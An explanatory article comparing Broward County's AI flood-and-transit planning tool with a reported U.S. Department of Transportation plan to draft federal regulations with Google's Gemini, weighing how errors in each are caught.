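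The organisation tried the tool on two real problems. In Historic Miramar, a redevelopment area of more than three square miles, the tool identified the roads that would carry the most traffic after new building and showed where they overlapped with flood zones. Across the county, planners used it to look for housing sites that could be safe from flooding and close to planned transit. A planner can ask which main roads in Miramar would be affected by three feet of water and get an answer in about 41 seconds on average.

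Staff and researchers from the University of Florida tested the prototype and found failed prompts, mismatched map legends and confusing outputs. Planners can correct its answers over time, which the organisation calls human-in-the-loop training. This differs from checking an answer before anyone uses it, because a correction may improve later maps but does not help a planner who has already relied on the faulty one. Stuart says that staff must validate the output and that final recommendations remain a matter of professional judgement.

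The organisation, assessing its own project, estimates that the tool cut planning time by about half in these cases. Stuart gives no error rate. Planners can still check a flooded road against an official flood map, so this is a sensible place to start.

ProPublica reported, based on department records and interviews with six staff members, that the U.S. Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations that apply nationwide. The plan concerns this rulemaking, not the planning of individual roads. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees in December 2025, one employee recalled, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Gemini's sample document looked like a proposed rule but apparently lacked the text that would go into the federal code.

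The department argues that the tools will speed up rule writing. Daniel Cohen, one of its lawyers, wrote that they would help rule writers "do our job better and faster". Gregory Zerzan, its general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to write the draft. The presenter acknowledged that staff would have to correct mistakes. In principle, the public can also object to a proposed rule before it takes effect. The department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment.

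Zerzan's own standard is harder to defend. According to meeting notes, he said, "We want good enough." The department's regulations help keep aircraft in the air and stop gas pipelines from exploding, and several employees thought the plan irresponsible. One expected the job to become proofreading. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the department, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. The department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer experienced people remain to check the rules.

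These accounts come from unnamed staff and leaked notes, while Broward's comes from the director who is promoting the project. None of them shows how many errors reach a final decision. Reviewers at the two agencies also have different tasks. A Broward planner asks a narrow question and can check the answer against a map, while a rule writer who receives a complete draft has to notice what is missing. In the draft shown at the demonstration, the missing material seems to have included the regulation itself.
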